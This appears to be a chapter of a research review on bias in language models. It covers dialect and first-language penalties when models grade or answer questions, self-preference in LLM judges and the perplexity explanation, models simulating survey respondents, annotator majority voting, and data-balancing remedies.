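A judge may also give a wrong mark because it misunderstands the text. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models understand dialect. The researchers used software to rewrite quiz questions in six varieties of English and left the answers unchanged. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o mini, the best of the three models, answered correctly in the original and in four of the six varieties.

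| Variety of English | Yes-or-no questions | Science exam questions | Questions on 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.7 | 97.7 | 71.5 |
| African American | 85.8 | 97.0 | 69.2 |
| Appalachian | 85.7 | 97.2 | 68.7 |
| Singaporean | 84.6 | 96.1 | 68.7 |
| Chicano | 87.2 | 97.6 | 65.4 |

Most of the losses are small. The largest, 6.1 points for Chicano English, is misleading because the dialect score covers only the 6,772 questions that the software changed, while the standard score covers 11,672. Of the changed questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly in standard English, it also answered 95.2% correctly in Chicano English. Its standard score on the changed questions therefore can't have been above about 68.7%, so the loss on them was at most 3.3 points.

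Pan and colleagues instead emphasize that, of the 57-subject questions GPT-4o mini answered correctly in standard English, it got 7.7% wrong in African American English. That figure leaves out the questions that went from wrong to right, about 3% of the total. Any rewording can change some answers in both directions, so the net loss of about two percentage points is a fairer measure of the dialect's effect.

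The smaller models generally lost more. Gemma 2B lost 3.6 points on yes-or-no questions in African American English and 4.8 in Singaporean English, although it gained 0.7 in Chicano English. Text written by people may be harder for models than these conversions, since Pan and colleagues cite research in which losses were larger on human-written African American English.

A few grammatical features caused much of the drop in accuracy. The researchers looked closely at three: "it's" used for "there is", a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, and "y'all". On the questions where one of these applied, that feature alone accounted for at least 45% of the drop. Leaving out "the" rarely mattered. Developers might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by training models on examples of a few constructions.

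### Marks for schoolwork

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, then marked every version out of 10, under instructions not to penalize grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows the average points the rewritten essays lost.

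| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception was a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen marked mathematics answers in non-native phrasing. The judges could check an answer such as x = 4 regardless of the student's phrasing, whereas an essay has no single correct answer.

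The essay results are harder to interpret because an argument rewritten as casual conversation may lose some precision, even if the writer tries to keep every point. Jadhav and colleagues assigned human scores to questions, not to each rewritten version, so the scores can't show whether a teacher following the same instructions would also have marked the informal essays down. Still, a drop of nearly two points out of 10 seems too large for lost precision to explain.

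### Non-native writers

Exam candidates write different essays, so researchers can't match their content exactly. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, compared essays that human examiners had placed in the same band (low, medium or high). The 12,100 essays came from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups. Gemma 3 27B graded them after further training on 480 other essays with human scores.

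Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Among essays that examiners had placed in the high band, the model agreed with them on 86% of those by German speakers and 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

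The number of essays from each group in the further training doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers supplied similar numbers, 56 and 52, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers supplied the most, 83, and also scored below average. Gayed did not examine the much larger body of text used in Gemma's original training.

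Some of the gap may reflect better writing by the European group. Examiners put 43% of its essays in the high band, compared with 22% of the East Asian group's, so its medium-band essays were probably nearer the top of that band. If true scores in each group follow a bell curve that fits these shares, this would explain only about 0.1 of the 0.33 points. Examiners' mistakes could explain more, because an essay wrongly placed in the medium band is more likely to belong in the high band if it comes from the stronger group. The public data contain only the bands, so Gayed could not compare the model's scores with the examiners' exact scores.

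A study of Japanese avoids most of this problem because it used matched texts and collected human ratings of both versions. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, took emails by learners of Japanese and versions of the same emails rewritten by native speakers. Each of 1,536 native speakers rated the writer of one email on a five-point scale. Six models rated 145 complete pairs. This is how much lower the learners' emails scored with the human raters and with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model:

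| What the raters judged | Human raters | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and clarity | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Intelligence, competence and education | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Friendliness, trustworthiness and consideration | 0.49 | about 0.22 |

All six models marked the learners down on all three scales, but mostly by less than people did. Every model's penalty was smaller than the human one on friendliness, trustworthiness and consideration.

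The models also scored learners differently according to their first language in 17 of 18 comparisons. The human ratings showed no significant difference, but small differences would have been hard to detect because each email had only about four human raters, whose opinions vary. One of the human results also came close to the usual threshold for significance.

### When marking down form is an error

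A language exam is supposed to reward standard grammar and vocabulary, so a low TOEFL score for frequent errors is correct. Rating a native speaker's email as more fluent than a learner's is also reasonable. But the two writers made the same request, so their wording is poor evidence that one of them is less considerate. The human raters also treated it as evidence, so a model that reproduced their scores perfectly would repeat the error.

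In mathematics and programming, a correct solution should earn the same mark in any dialect the grader can understand. How an essay should be marked depends on the purpose of the assignment. If a teacher wants to assess formal writing, slang should lower the mark, but Jadhav and colleagues explicitly told the judges to ignore slang.

Dialect can also carry statistical information. If jobs are unevenly distributed among speakers of different dialects, a model can use those base rates to guess a stranger's job more accurately. But an employer needs to know whether a particular applicant can do the work. The applicant's qualifications are much better evidence of that than the base rate, which may itself reflect earlier discrimination. In an imaginary trial, the dialect of a defendant's tweet is not evidence of whether the defendant committed the crime.

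### The perplexity explanation

One explanation for these penalties is that judges give higher scores to text they would have been likely to generate. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives each word, or piece of a word, a typical probability of one half, and 4 if the typical probability is a quarter.

Models assign higher probability to standard English, even where dialect would fit better. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested favored standard continuations after text in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". Pan and colleagues found that their dialect questions had higher perplexity than the originals. The increase was largest for Singaporean English, which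 also generally had the largest drop in accuracy.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed perplexity as an explanation for a different bias, judges' tendency to favour their own answers. They used a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared answers from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because people preferred GPT-4 in 88% of the cases where they chose a winner, so an unsure judge would often be right to choose GPT-4.

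To test the explanation, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of both answers for each of six open models acting as judges. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge chose a given answer in each group with how often the human did. The human choices were a necessary control because people also tend to prefer familiar text, and a badly written answer may be both worse and less probable.

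Four of the six judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When perplexity differences were similar, it made little difference to most judges whether they had written the answer themselves. This supports the idea that familiarity causes their apparent favouritism towards their own answers. Perplexities were not available from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, but later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same general pattern.

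If this is right, the probabilities a judge gives to different texts would bias it against any writer whose style was rare in its training data. Adding more text in that style to its training data should then reduce the penalty.

### Evidence that perplexity is not enough

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) supports part of the explanation. It examined judges that favour answers by related models, such as an earlier version from the same developer. Answers from the judge's own family had an average perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured favouritism by 61%. But related models may also have similar standards for a good answer, which would give their answers both lower perplexity and higher ratings even if perplexity itself did not affect the ratings.

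Other evidence suggests that models can still favour their own output among texts that are familiar to them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether computer programs had passed specific tests, and software could verify the results. Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, nine open models wrongly passed their own failures at 1.48 times the rate for failures by unrelated models. The corresponding ratio was only 1.03 in a medical test whose correct scores came from a vote among models.

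The ratio of 1.48 is evidence that low perplexity doesn't fully explain the favouritism, but a quarter of the data is a broad group, and a judge's own programs may still have had lower perplexity than the others in it. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges excused their own programs more when they recognized them, with a ratio of 1.88 for recognized programs and 0.72 for the rest. Low perplexity may have been one of the clues they used to recognize them. Like the dialect bias, favouritism was stronger when judges compared two answers directly.

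In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the judges' own writing style out of the material being scored. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same 200 ready-made sentences. They then scored all the sets on a seven-point scale, with the identity of the model that chose each set hidden. Seven gave their own sets higher average scores. The average advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

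This result shows that apparent favouritism can come from differences in quality. It doesn't count against the perplexity explanation, because every set used sentences from the same source and none had the judge's own wording. In the second half of the experiment, judges gave sets labelled "your own selection" an average of about 0.4 points more than sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Because the sentences stayed the same when the label changed, their perplexity can't explain the difference.

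*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares perplexity and language most directly. Seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, sometimes with one in English and the other in one of 14 languages. Most of the judges leaned towards English answers when the question was also in English. In the perplexity tests, the correlation between an answer's perplexity and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences.

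The judge M-Prometheus-14B favoured an English answer more when the competing answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English, even when the difference in perplexity was the same. Perplexity explained less of the bias against languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, than of the bias against other languages. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity measurements contain errors, which would make language seem more important than it is. Some judges also performed close to chance in Yoruba and Swahili, so they may not have understood the answers. The study is good evidence of a bias that measured perplexity doesn't explain, but it can't show that this bias is prejudice against the speakers.

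### Unfamiliarity or learned prejudice

For African American English, the evidence for learned prejudice is stronger. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models had lower perplexity on the dialect but associated its speakers with more negative stereotypes. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the stereotypes should have weakened as perplexity fell. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately distorted text also showed that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results.

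The larger models may have become more prejudiced because they were better at recognizing the dialect. Their training data included text that mocks it, and a model can't apply a stereotype to a dialect it doesn't recognize. Adding more text of the same kind could therefore make models more familiar with the dialect without removing the prejudice. In that case, the prejudice would be a structural distortion. Filters that remove dialect from web text could cause the opposite problem by leaving models too little of it to learn from.

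Kondapally and colleagues sometimes told the models which dialect each tweet was in. If unfamiliar wording caused the gaps, these labels should have reduced them by making the wording less surprising. The labels did reduce the gaps slightly when DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B rated the tweets separately, but increased them when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini saw the tweets together. Hofmann and colleagues named a race rather than a dialect, which may be why their models responded so favourably.

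A grading experiment could separate the causes more clearly by rewriting each standard answer twice, once in a stigmatized dialect and once in an uncommon but unstigmatized style, such as old-fashioned prose, with the same perplexity for the judge. Equal penalties would suggest that the judge marks down unfamiliar writing, while a larger penalty for the dialect would suggest a learned association with its speakers. The judge would also have to restate each answer correctly before marking it, since a misunderstanding could produce the same gap. None of the grading studies described here included all of these controls.

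## Comparisons of language models' answers with surveys and human annotators

An opinion poll has a definite result, unlike essay marking, where no single mark is correct. If 30% of widowed people in a national survey favour a policy, researchers can ask a language model what widowed people think of it, or tell the model to answer as a widowed person, and compare its answers with the survey.

Researchers and companies already use models in place of respondents. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) reports that Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of its survey panel in 2026 by giving a model each person's profile and earlier answers. Small groups are the most tempting to simulate because they are the hardest to interview. One wave of a major American panel includes only about 30 Black Republicans (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026, *Large language models simulate intersectional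 synthetic identities*), while a model can cheaply simulate a thousand.

### Scoring a model against a survey

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed a method that many later studies use. They gave 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter, set aside the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They could then compare this distribution with the answers of the American public, or of any of 60 groups within it.

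To simulate a group's answers, researchers describe a member of the group in the prompt. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers and found three common formats: a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person description ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and a short interview in which the person has already stated her race and gender. Some papers use a name, such as Ms. Garcia, instead of a label. In tests of five open models, interviews and names led to fewer stereotypes and to survey answers closer to those of real people.

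Survey answers often have an order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so a near miss should count for less than a distant one. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving everyone by one answer counts as 1. Suppose everybody in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always gives the next answer down is at a distance of 1, and a model that always answers "not at all" is at a distance of 3. Santurkar and colleagues convert this into a score and average it over the questions:

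alignment = 1 − distance/(number of answers − 1)

The two models would score 0.67 and 0.

Other researchers measure variety separately, by dividing the variance of the model's answers by the variance of people's answers. Suppose half of a group chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the other half chooses 4. The average is 3 and the variance is 1. A model that answers 3 every time has the right average but a variance ratio of 0. Some papers divide standard deviations instead, and a ratio of 0.5 between standard deviations equals a variance ratio of 0.25.

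Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Tuning on human feedback increased the difference and changed which groups the models most resembled. The base model ada had an alignment of 0.81 with very conservative Americans and 0.79 with very liberal ones, while the tuned model text-davinci-003 had alignments of 0.66 and 0.71. The tuned model also put approval of Joe Biden above 99%, an extreme example of how preference tuning can exaggerate majorities. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly, and describing a group in the prompt helped only modestly. These models are now obsolete, but later studies found some of the same problems in newer ones.

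### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, identified two faults in simulated respondents. A model misportrays a group when it answers as outsiders imagine the group's members would, instead of as the members do, and it flattens a group when it makes the group look more uniform than it is.

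They trace misportrayal to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. Sighted writers may use the phrase "a blind person" at least as often as blind writers do, so a model learns what follows the phrase partly from sighted people.

To test this, they ran studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities and nine open-ended questions. They collected answers from members of each group and imitations by outsiders, then checked which were closer to the answers of four models from 2023. For the question of what it is like to belong to the group, they compared each model's answers using six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two questions where identity was relevant but less central,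 including one about immigration, this was true in 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that the result for White people arises because White Americans rarely mention their own race, so the words "White person" come mostly from others. If so, White people describing themselves as White are a minority case in the training text, even though White people wrote much of it. More web text would not correct this, because it would also lack information about its authors. Misportrayal is therefore a structural distortion, though text labeled with its authors' identities might reduce it.

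Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute flattening to a training objective that rewards more likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, including those of minority answers. Later training can remove minority answers, and so can a rule that reports only the most probable answer.

Models seem to flatten some groups more than others. When Lutz and colleagues asked models to write self-descriptions, those for non-binary people varied least, and those for men were among the most varied. Descriptions of Hispanic and Middle Eastern people also varied less than others. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic people were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. The researchers did not compare the texts with self-descriptions written by people, so the results show that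 the models treated groups unequally but not how accurate each portrayal was.

### Differences between groups

Flattening can also mean making groups look more alike than they are. Wang, Shan and Ku measured this with 1,000 people from a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 Americans from an International Social Survey Programme survey on national identity. They had eleven open models use each person's demographic record and eight earlier answers to predict the person's answers to other questions. They then looked at about 1,280 cases in each survey where two groups' real answers to a question clearly differed by five percentage points or more.

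In the median model, the simulated differences were about a fifth of their real size. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other.

An ordinary statistical model that used the same information recovered 74% of the real size in the Pew survey and 55% in the other, so the records contained much of what the language models missed. But the statistical model had learned from other people's answers to the same questions, and no such answers exist for a new question. Its results are therefore more useful as a guide to what was possible than as a fair comparison with the language models.

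The language models did much better on people's circumstances than on their attitudes. The table shows the percentage of real differences in the Pew survey that each kind of model reproduced in the right direction.

| Type of question | Median language model | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, such as savings and debts | 76 | 92 |
| Attitudes, such as what government should do | 22 | 77 |

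The models reversed some differences between groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government was not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven models' answers, atheists were more likely to say so. Larger models made fewer of these errors, but the best models still reproduced about 60% of the Pew differences, compared with 82% for the statistical model. The tests included GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, so newer systems have the problem too.

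Wang, Shan and Ku tested where the simulated differences came from by giving the models each person's own earlier answers with somebody else's demographic record. In the survey, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own shares, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. In the median model, the gap was 51 points when people were grouped by the income in the swapped record, but only 2 points when they were grouped by their real income. The model could therefore reproduce a well-known difference while using little information about it from the person's own answers.

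In smaller models, even the label may have little effect. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, replaced the whole identity in a prompt and measured how far the predicted answers moved. The shift was less than 2% of total prediction error in Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and 3.9% in the version trained to follow instructions. In one example, the predicted gap between two age groups was 1.7 points, while the real gap was 11 points.

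Mistral-7B contained some information about how the groups differed. Robbani found that groups with similar opinions tended to have similar internal representations, with correlations of up to 0.63 between the two kinds of similarity. But this information was too coarse to rank the groups on a particular question. Predicting each group's answer as the average of other groups' real answers to that question was more accurate than using either the model's own answers or predictions from its internal representations.

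Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the opposite of flattening for some identities. Telling GPT-4o mini that somebody supported a particular party changed the answers of 13% of simulated respondents on average, when the real difference from the general public was 7%. This is compatible with the small differences that Wang, Shan and Ku measured, because the 13% figure includes changes in any direction, while their ratio includes only changes in the direction of the real difference. A model can give a group distinctive answers that have little to do with the group's real opinions.

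Models did worse when identities were combined. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that, among real respondents, the effects of two identities roughly add together. Suppose support for a policy is 10 points above the national average among Black respondents and 15 points below it among Republicans. Support among Black Republicans would then be about 5 points below average, but a model that uses only the party label would put it 15 points below.

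The researchers tested eight models by comparing patterns of error. If a model used both identities, its errors for the combined group should resemble the sum of its errors for each identity. In 75% to 82% of cases, the errors for one identity alone were a better match. The expected rate was 40% for a model that used both identities and 84% for a model that used only one, so the models were close to using only one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than older models. The models barely favoured the identity that mattered more in reality, and they tended to discard race and religion, which had the strongest real effects. Models are therefore likely to give people with an unusual combination of traits the answers of a more common group.

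### Variety within a group

Some models also give answers that vary too little from person to person. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked three models to predict the answers of 340 Americans to two questions about vaccines. The models received each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party. The table shows the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the real answers.

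| Predictor | Are vaccines safe? | Confidence in federal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.64 | 0.70 |

Some loss of variety is normal, because six facts about a person can't fully determine an opinion, and a method that predicts everyone's most likely answer will usually vary less than people do. But GPT-5.4-mini's answers varied far less than the statistical model's, which show how much variety such a method can keep.

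Predictions can also be inaccurate when the ratio is above 1. Only 4% of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.62 steps on the five-point scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, which suggests that it exaggerated Republican scepticism. A quarter of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, but all three models almost never predicted that answer.

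Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, looked at when the variety disappears. The test used 10,000 answers from twelve countries in the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a real respondent's background and general values, and the model predicted the person's answer to one of six questions. Here are the results for successive versions of one model, with the standard deviation of its predictions as a share of the human figure:

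| Version | Standard deviation, relative to people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After training on example answers | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference tuning | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After further training on survey answers | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The base model's answers varied too much, and some of that variation was probably error. But its distributions were closer to the human ones than those of any other model in the study. Imitating example answers then halved the spread of its answers and barely improved accuracy.

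This differs from what the theory of preference tuning would suggest, since preference tuning slightly increased the variety here. One possible reason is that training on example answers makes a model favor a single reply. Ziaei also used each model's most probable answer, which can hide variety that remains in the probabilities. But sampling answers from the two survey-trained models in proportion to their probabilities restored almost none of the variety.

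The loss of variation differed widely between countries. In WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), the survey-trained model kept 70% to 87% of the human standard deviation. In Nigeria it kept 11%, or about 1% of the variance. The gap between WEIRD and other countries appeared during the general training, and the survey training widened it. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, showed only a small gap at every stage, so a large gap is not inevitable.

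The survey training used 100,000 real answers from all twelve countries, including Nigeria, but this was not enough, and the training objective helps to explain why. Always predicting the most common answer in each country would get 63.2% of the test answers right, more than any of the models did, but would show no variety within a country. Training that rewards correct guesses about individuals can therefore push a model towards a national stereotype even when the data are accurate and every country is represented.

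### Models as estimators of group opinion

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for using models to describe groups. It points out that many researchers only need an average, such as the share of women who would find a comment toxic, and not a simulated person. People asked to estimate that share also have to guess, even if they are women.

The researchers used 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people had said whether they personally found it toxic, which gave the true share of each group that did, to within sampling error. Other people and several language models then estimated these shares. On average, a single estimate from any of three GPT models was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when people were estimating the opinions of their own group.

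People did worse for two reasons. Their guesses varied widely, and on average they underestimated how many group members would object. They were less accurate still about other groups, especially when women estimated men's opinions. For k guesses averaged together, Amin and colleagues write the expected squared error as

bias² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V/k

where V is the variance of a single guess and ρ is the correlation between different people's errors. More guesses shrink only the last term. Averaging over a larger crowd therefore helps at first and then stops helping, because people share some of the same misconceptions.

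For women, one model estimate was also about as accurate as asking three to five women for their own opinions. This is a modest result, because a few women's answers give only a crude estimate of what women think overall. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. Using one woman's yes or no to estimate that share gives an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A model that guessed 80% would have a squared error of only 0.04, which is what a random sample of six women would achieve on average. On a comment this divisive, an estimate can be wrong by more than 20 points and still match three to five women. The comparison with people who were estimating the same share is fairer and more informative, and the models did better in it.

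Amin and colleagues also found that the advantage weakens in some cases. In a second data set on the safety of chatbot conversations, a model's errors grew as the groups became more specific and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People did better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting models reason before answering sometimes made them less accurate, apparently because they began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react.

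*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen respondents whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate. Across 961 older survey questions, the sixteen models tested were as accurate as samples of 6 to 23 respondents, and the larger and higher-tier models did better. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49 respondents.

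The best model estimated the answers of a subgroup of Americans as accurately as a survey of 27 members of that group would. Assuming that the group agreed with the whole population was as accurate as surveying 15 members. When the researchers put the whole population's real answers in the prompt, the model's estimate was as accurate as surveying 163. On a question that divides a group 60 to 40, this would reduce the model's typical error from about 9 percentage points to about 4.

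This last result is important evidence against the general claim that models can't tell groups apart. The model removed about nine-tenths of the squared error that came from treating a subgroup like everyone else. However, some of the twenty subgroups were defined by party, ideology or vote in the 2024 election, and these probably account for much of the improvement because their differences are large and well documented. The result may not extend to religious or ethnic minorities.

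Accuracy was also uneven. The worst tenth of questions produced half of the best model's squared error, and in three collections that included populations with less presence online, that model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents. Asking several models helped little. On the older questions, all sixteen together were as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best one alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

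### Why a good average can hide real differences

A model can estimate each group's opinion fairly well and still miss the difference between groups. Suppose 40% of one group and 50% of another support a policy, and a model estimates 46% for both. Its errors of 6 and 4 points are about as small as the typical error from interviewing 94 people in each group, but its estimates show none of the 10-point difference between the groups.

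A survey of 94 people in each group would also measure the difference poorly, with a typical error of about seven points. But that error would be random, as likely to exaggerate the gap as to shrink it, and interviewing more people would reduce the error. Asking the model again would do little to reduce its error, because it would give roughly the same answer.

An accurate average is also a poor measure of how much opinions vary when a question has more than two possible answers. A group in which everyone chooses 3 on a five-point scale has the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 5. Amin and colleagues state that estimating an average is easier than recovering the full range of opinion.

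For yes-or-no questions, by contrast, the share who say yes determines the whole distribution, and how the model is asked matters most. A model might correctly estimate that 60% of a group would say yes, but say yes every time it answers as a member of that group. A thousand such individual answers would wrongly suggest that the group was unanimous. Amin and colleagues asked models for the share, whereas Ziaei asked them to answer as individuals, so the two studies gave models different tasks.

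### How majority voting removes minority readings

Human annotators supply many of the labels that developers use to train and test models. Several people usually label each item, and the developer often keeps only the majority's answer. This can remove a minority view from the data before training or testing begins.

Suppose a phrase appears in 1,000 comments and one person in five reads it as an insult. A developer assigns each comment to randomly chosen annotators and takes a majority vote.

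| Annotators per comment | Comments labelled insulting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 3 | about 104 |
| 5 | about 58 |
| 9 | about 20 |

A model trained on the single labels could learn that 20% of readers see an insult, while one trained on the nine-person majority votes would estimate 2%. This distortion is structural, because hiring more annotators makes it worse. Keeping every individual label would avoid it without more interviews or annotation.

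Majority voting makes sense when dissenting annotators have made a mistake, such as misreading the instructions, but less sense when they know something the others don't. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data annotation and argue that standard practice treats both kinds of disagreement as noise. They cite research in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech that targeted their own racial group. They also report that some annotators, afraid of losing pay, give the answer they think the client wants, so a minority reading may never be recorded.

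A more informative test for this is whether a model agrees with individual annotators more often than they agree with each other. In the example, two annotators would agree on a comment 68% of the time, while a model that always gave the most common reading would agree with an individual annotator 80% of the time. The model would agree with the majority label even more often, 94% of the time, but that difference is less informative because people also agree with the majority more often than with individuals. One annotator would agree with the majority of five others about 77% of the time.

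Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies under the same written rules. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that the coders disagreed on, and clearer rules increased agreement both among the coders and between the coders and the models. These results give little sign that models merely repeat a majority view in this kind of work.

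The three coders were the paper's authors, all doctoral students trained in political science. Their agreement with the models is good evidence of how well the models apply a rule to a text, but it can't show whether the models would agree with members of a group that reads the texts differently.

The results are more mixed across a wider range of tasks. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. For each item, they replaced one randomly chosen human label with the model's. A model passed on a data set if agreement among the labels did not fall by more than a small margin. Models passed in 35% of model and data set pairs under standard instructions, and in 47% when the researchers chose the best instructions for each pair.

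In many of the successful cases, agreement rose after the replacement. The model may have been a more careful annotator than the person it replaced, or it may have given the common reading where that person gave a minority one. Either would raise overall agreement, so Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately within each group of annotators when their different perspectives matter. This requires knowing which group each label came from, but many existing data sets don't even record which annotator gave each label.

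## Trials of remedies: curation, reweighting and changed objectives

Storing every annotator's label takes a developer almost no work. Most other remedies take more, and each addresses only some kinds of error. Developers can change the records, the training objective, how they get answers from a language model, or how people use its output.

### Adding records

Zhioua and colleagues tested the most obvious remedy, adding data from the underrepresented group, on Dutch census records. They trained models on 100 men and a growing number of randomly chosen women, from 2 up to 100, and repeated each step with 50 different samples. As the numbers evened out, the gap between men and women grew on every measure except AUC. The other measures included false positive rates, false negative rates and overall error. They found a similar pattern with other types of model, with other data sets, and when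 they kept 100 women and added men instead.

A likely reason is that a model with only two women to learn from has to treat women much like men. With 100, it can learn from the records that women had fewer favourable outcomes, and rate them lower. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions and found that sex contributed more as the data became more balanced.

Adding only women with favourable outcomes narrowed the gap. Suppose the data has favourable outcomes for 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Adding 75 women with favourable outcomes raises the women's rate to 105 out of 175, or 60%, the same as the men's. This deliberately gives the model the wrong base rate for women. A lender may want that if past discrimination produced the difference, but in medicine it could repeat the mistake in the liver-disease study, where balancing changed how common the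 disease appeared to be. Zhioua and colleagues also distinguish between tasks. They expect extra minority records to help with tasks such as face recognition and detecting rare diseases, but to reinforce an unfair link in loans and college admissions.

They also tried reweighing, which gives some records more influence in training and requires no new ones. They used data altered so that 90% of men and 10% of women had favourable outcomes. With large training sets, reweighing brought the gap close to zero, even when one sex was very scarce. With small training sets, it reduced the gap much less. A second method, which builds fairness constraints into training, made the gap worse when one group was extremely scarce.

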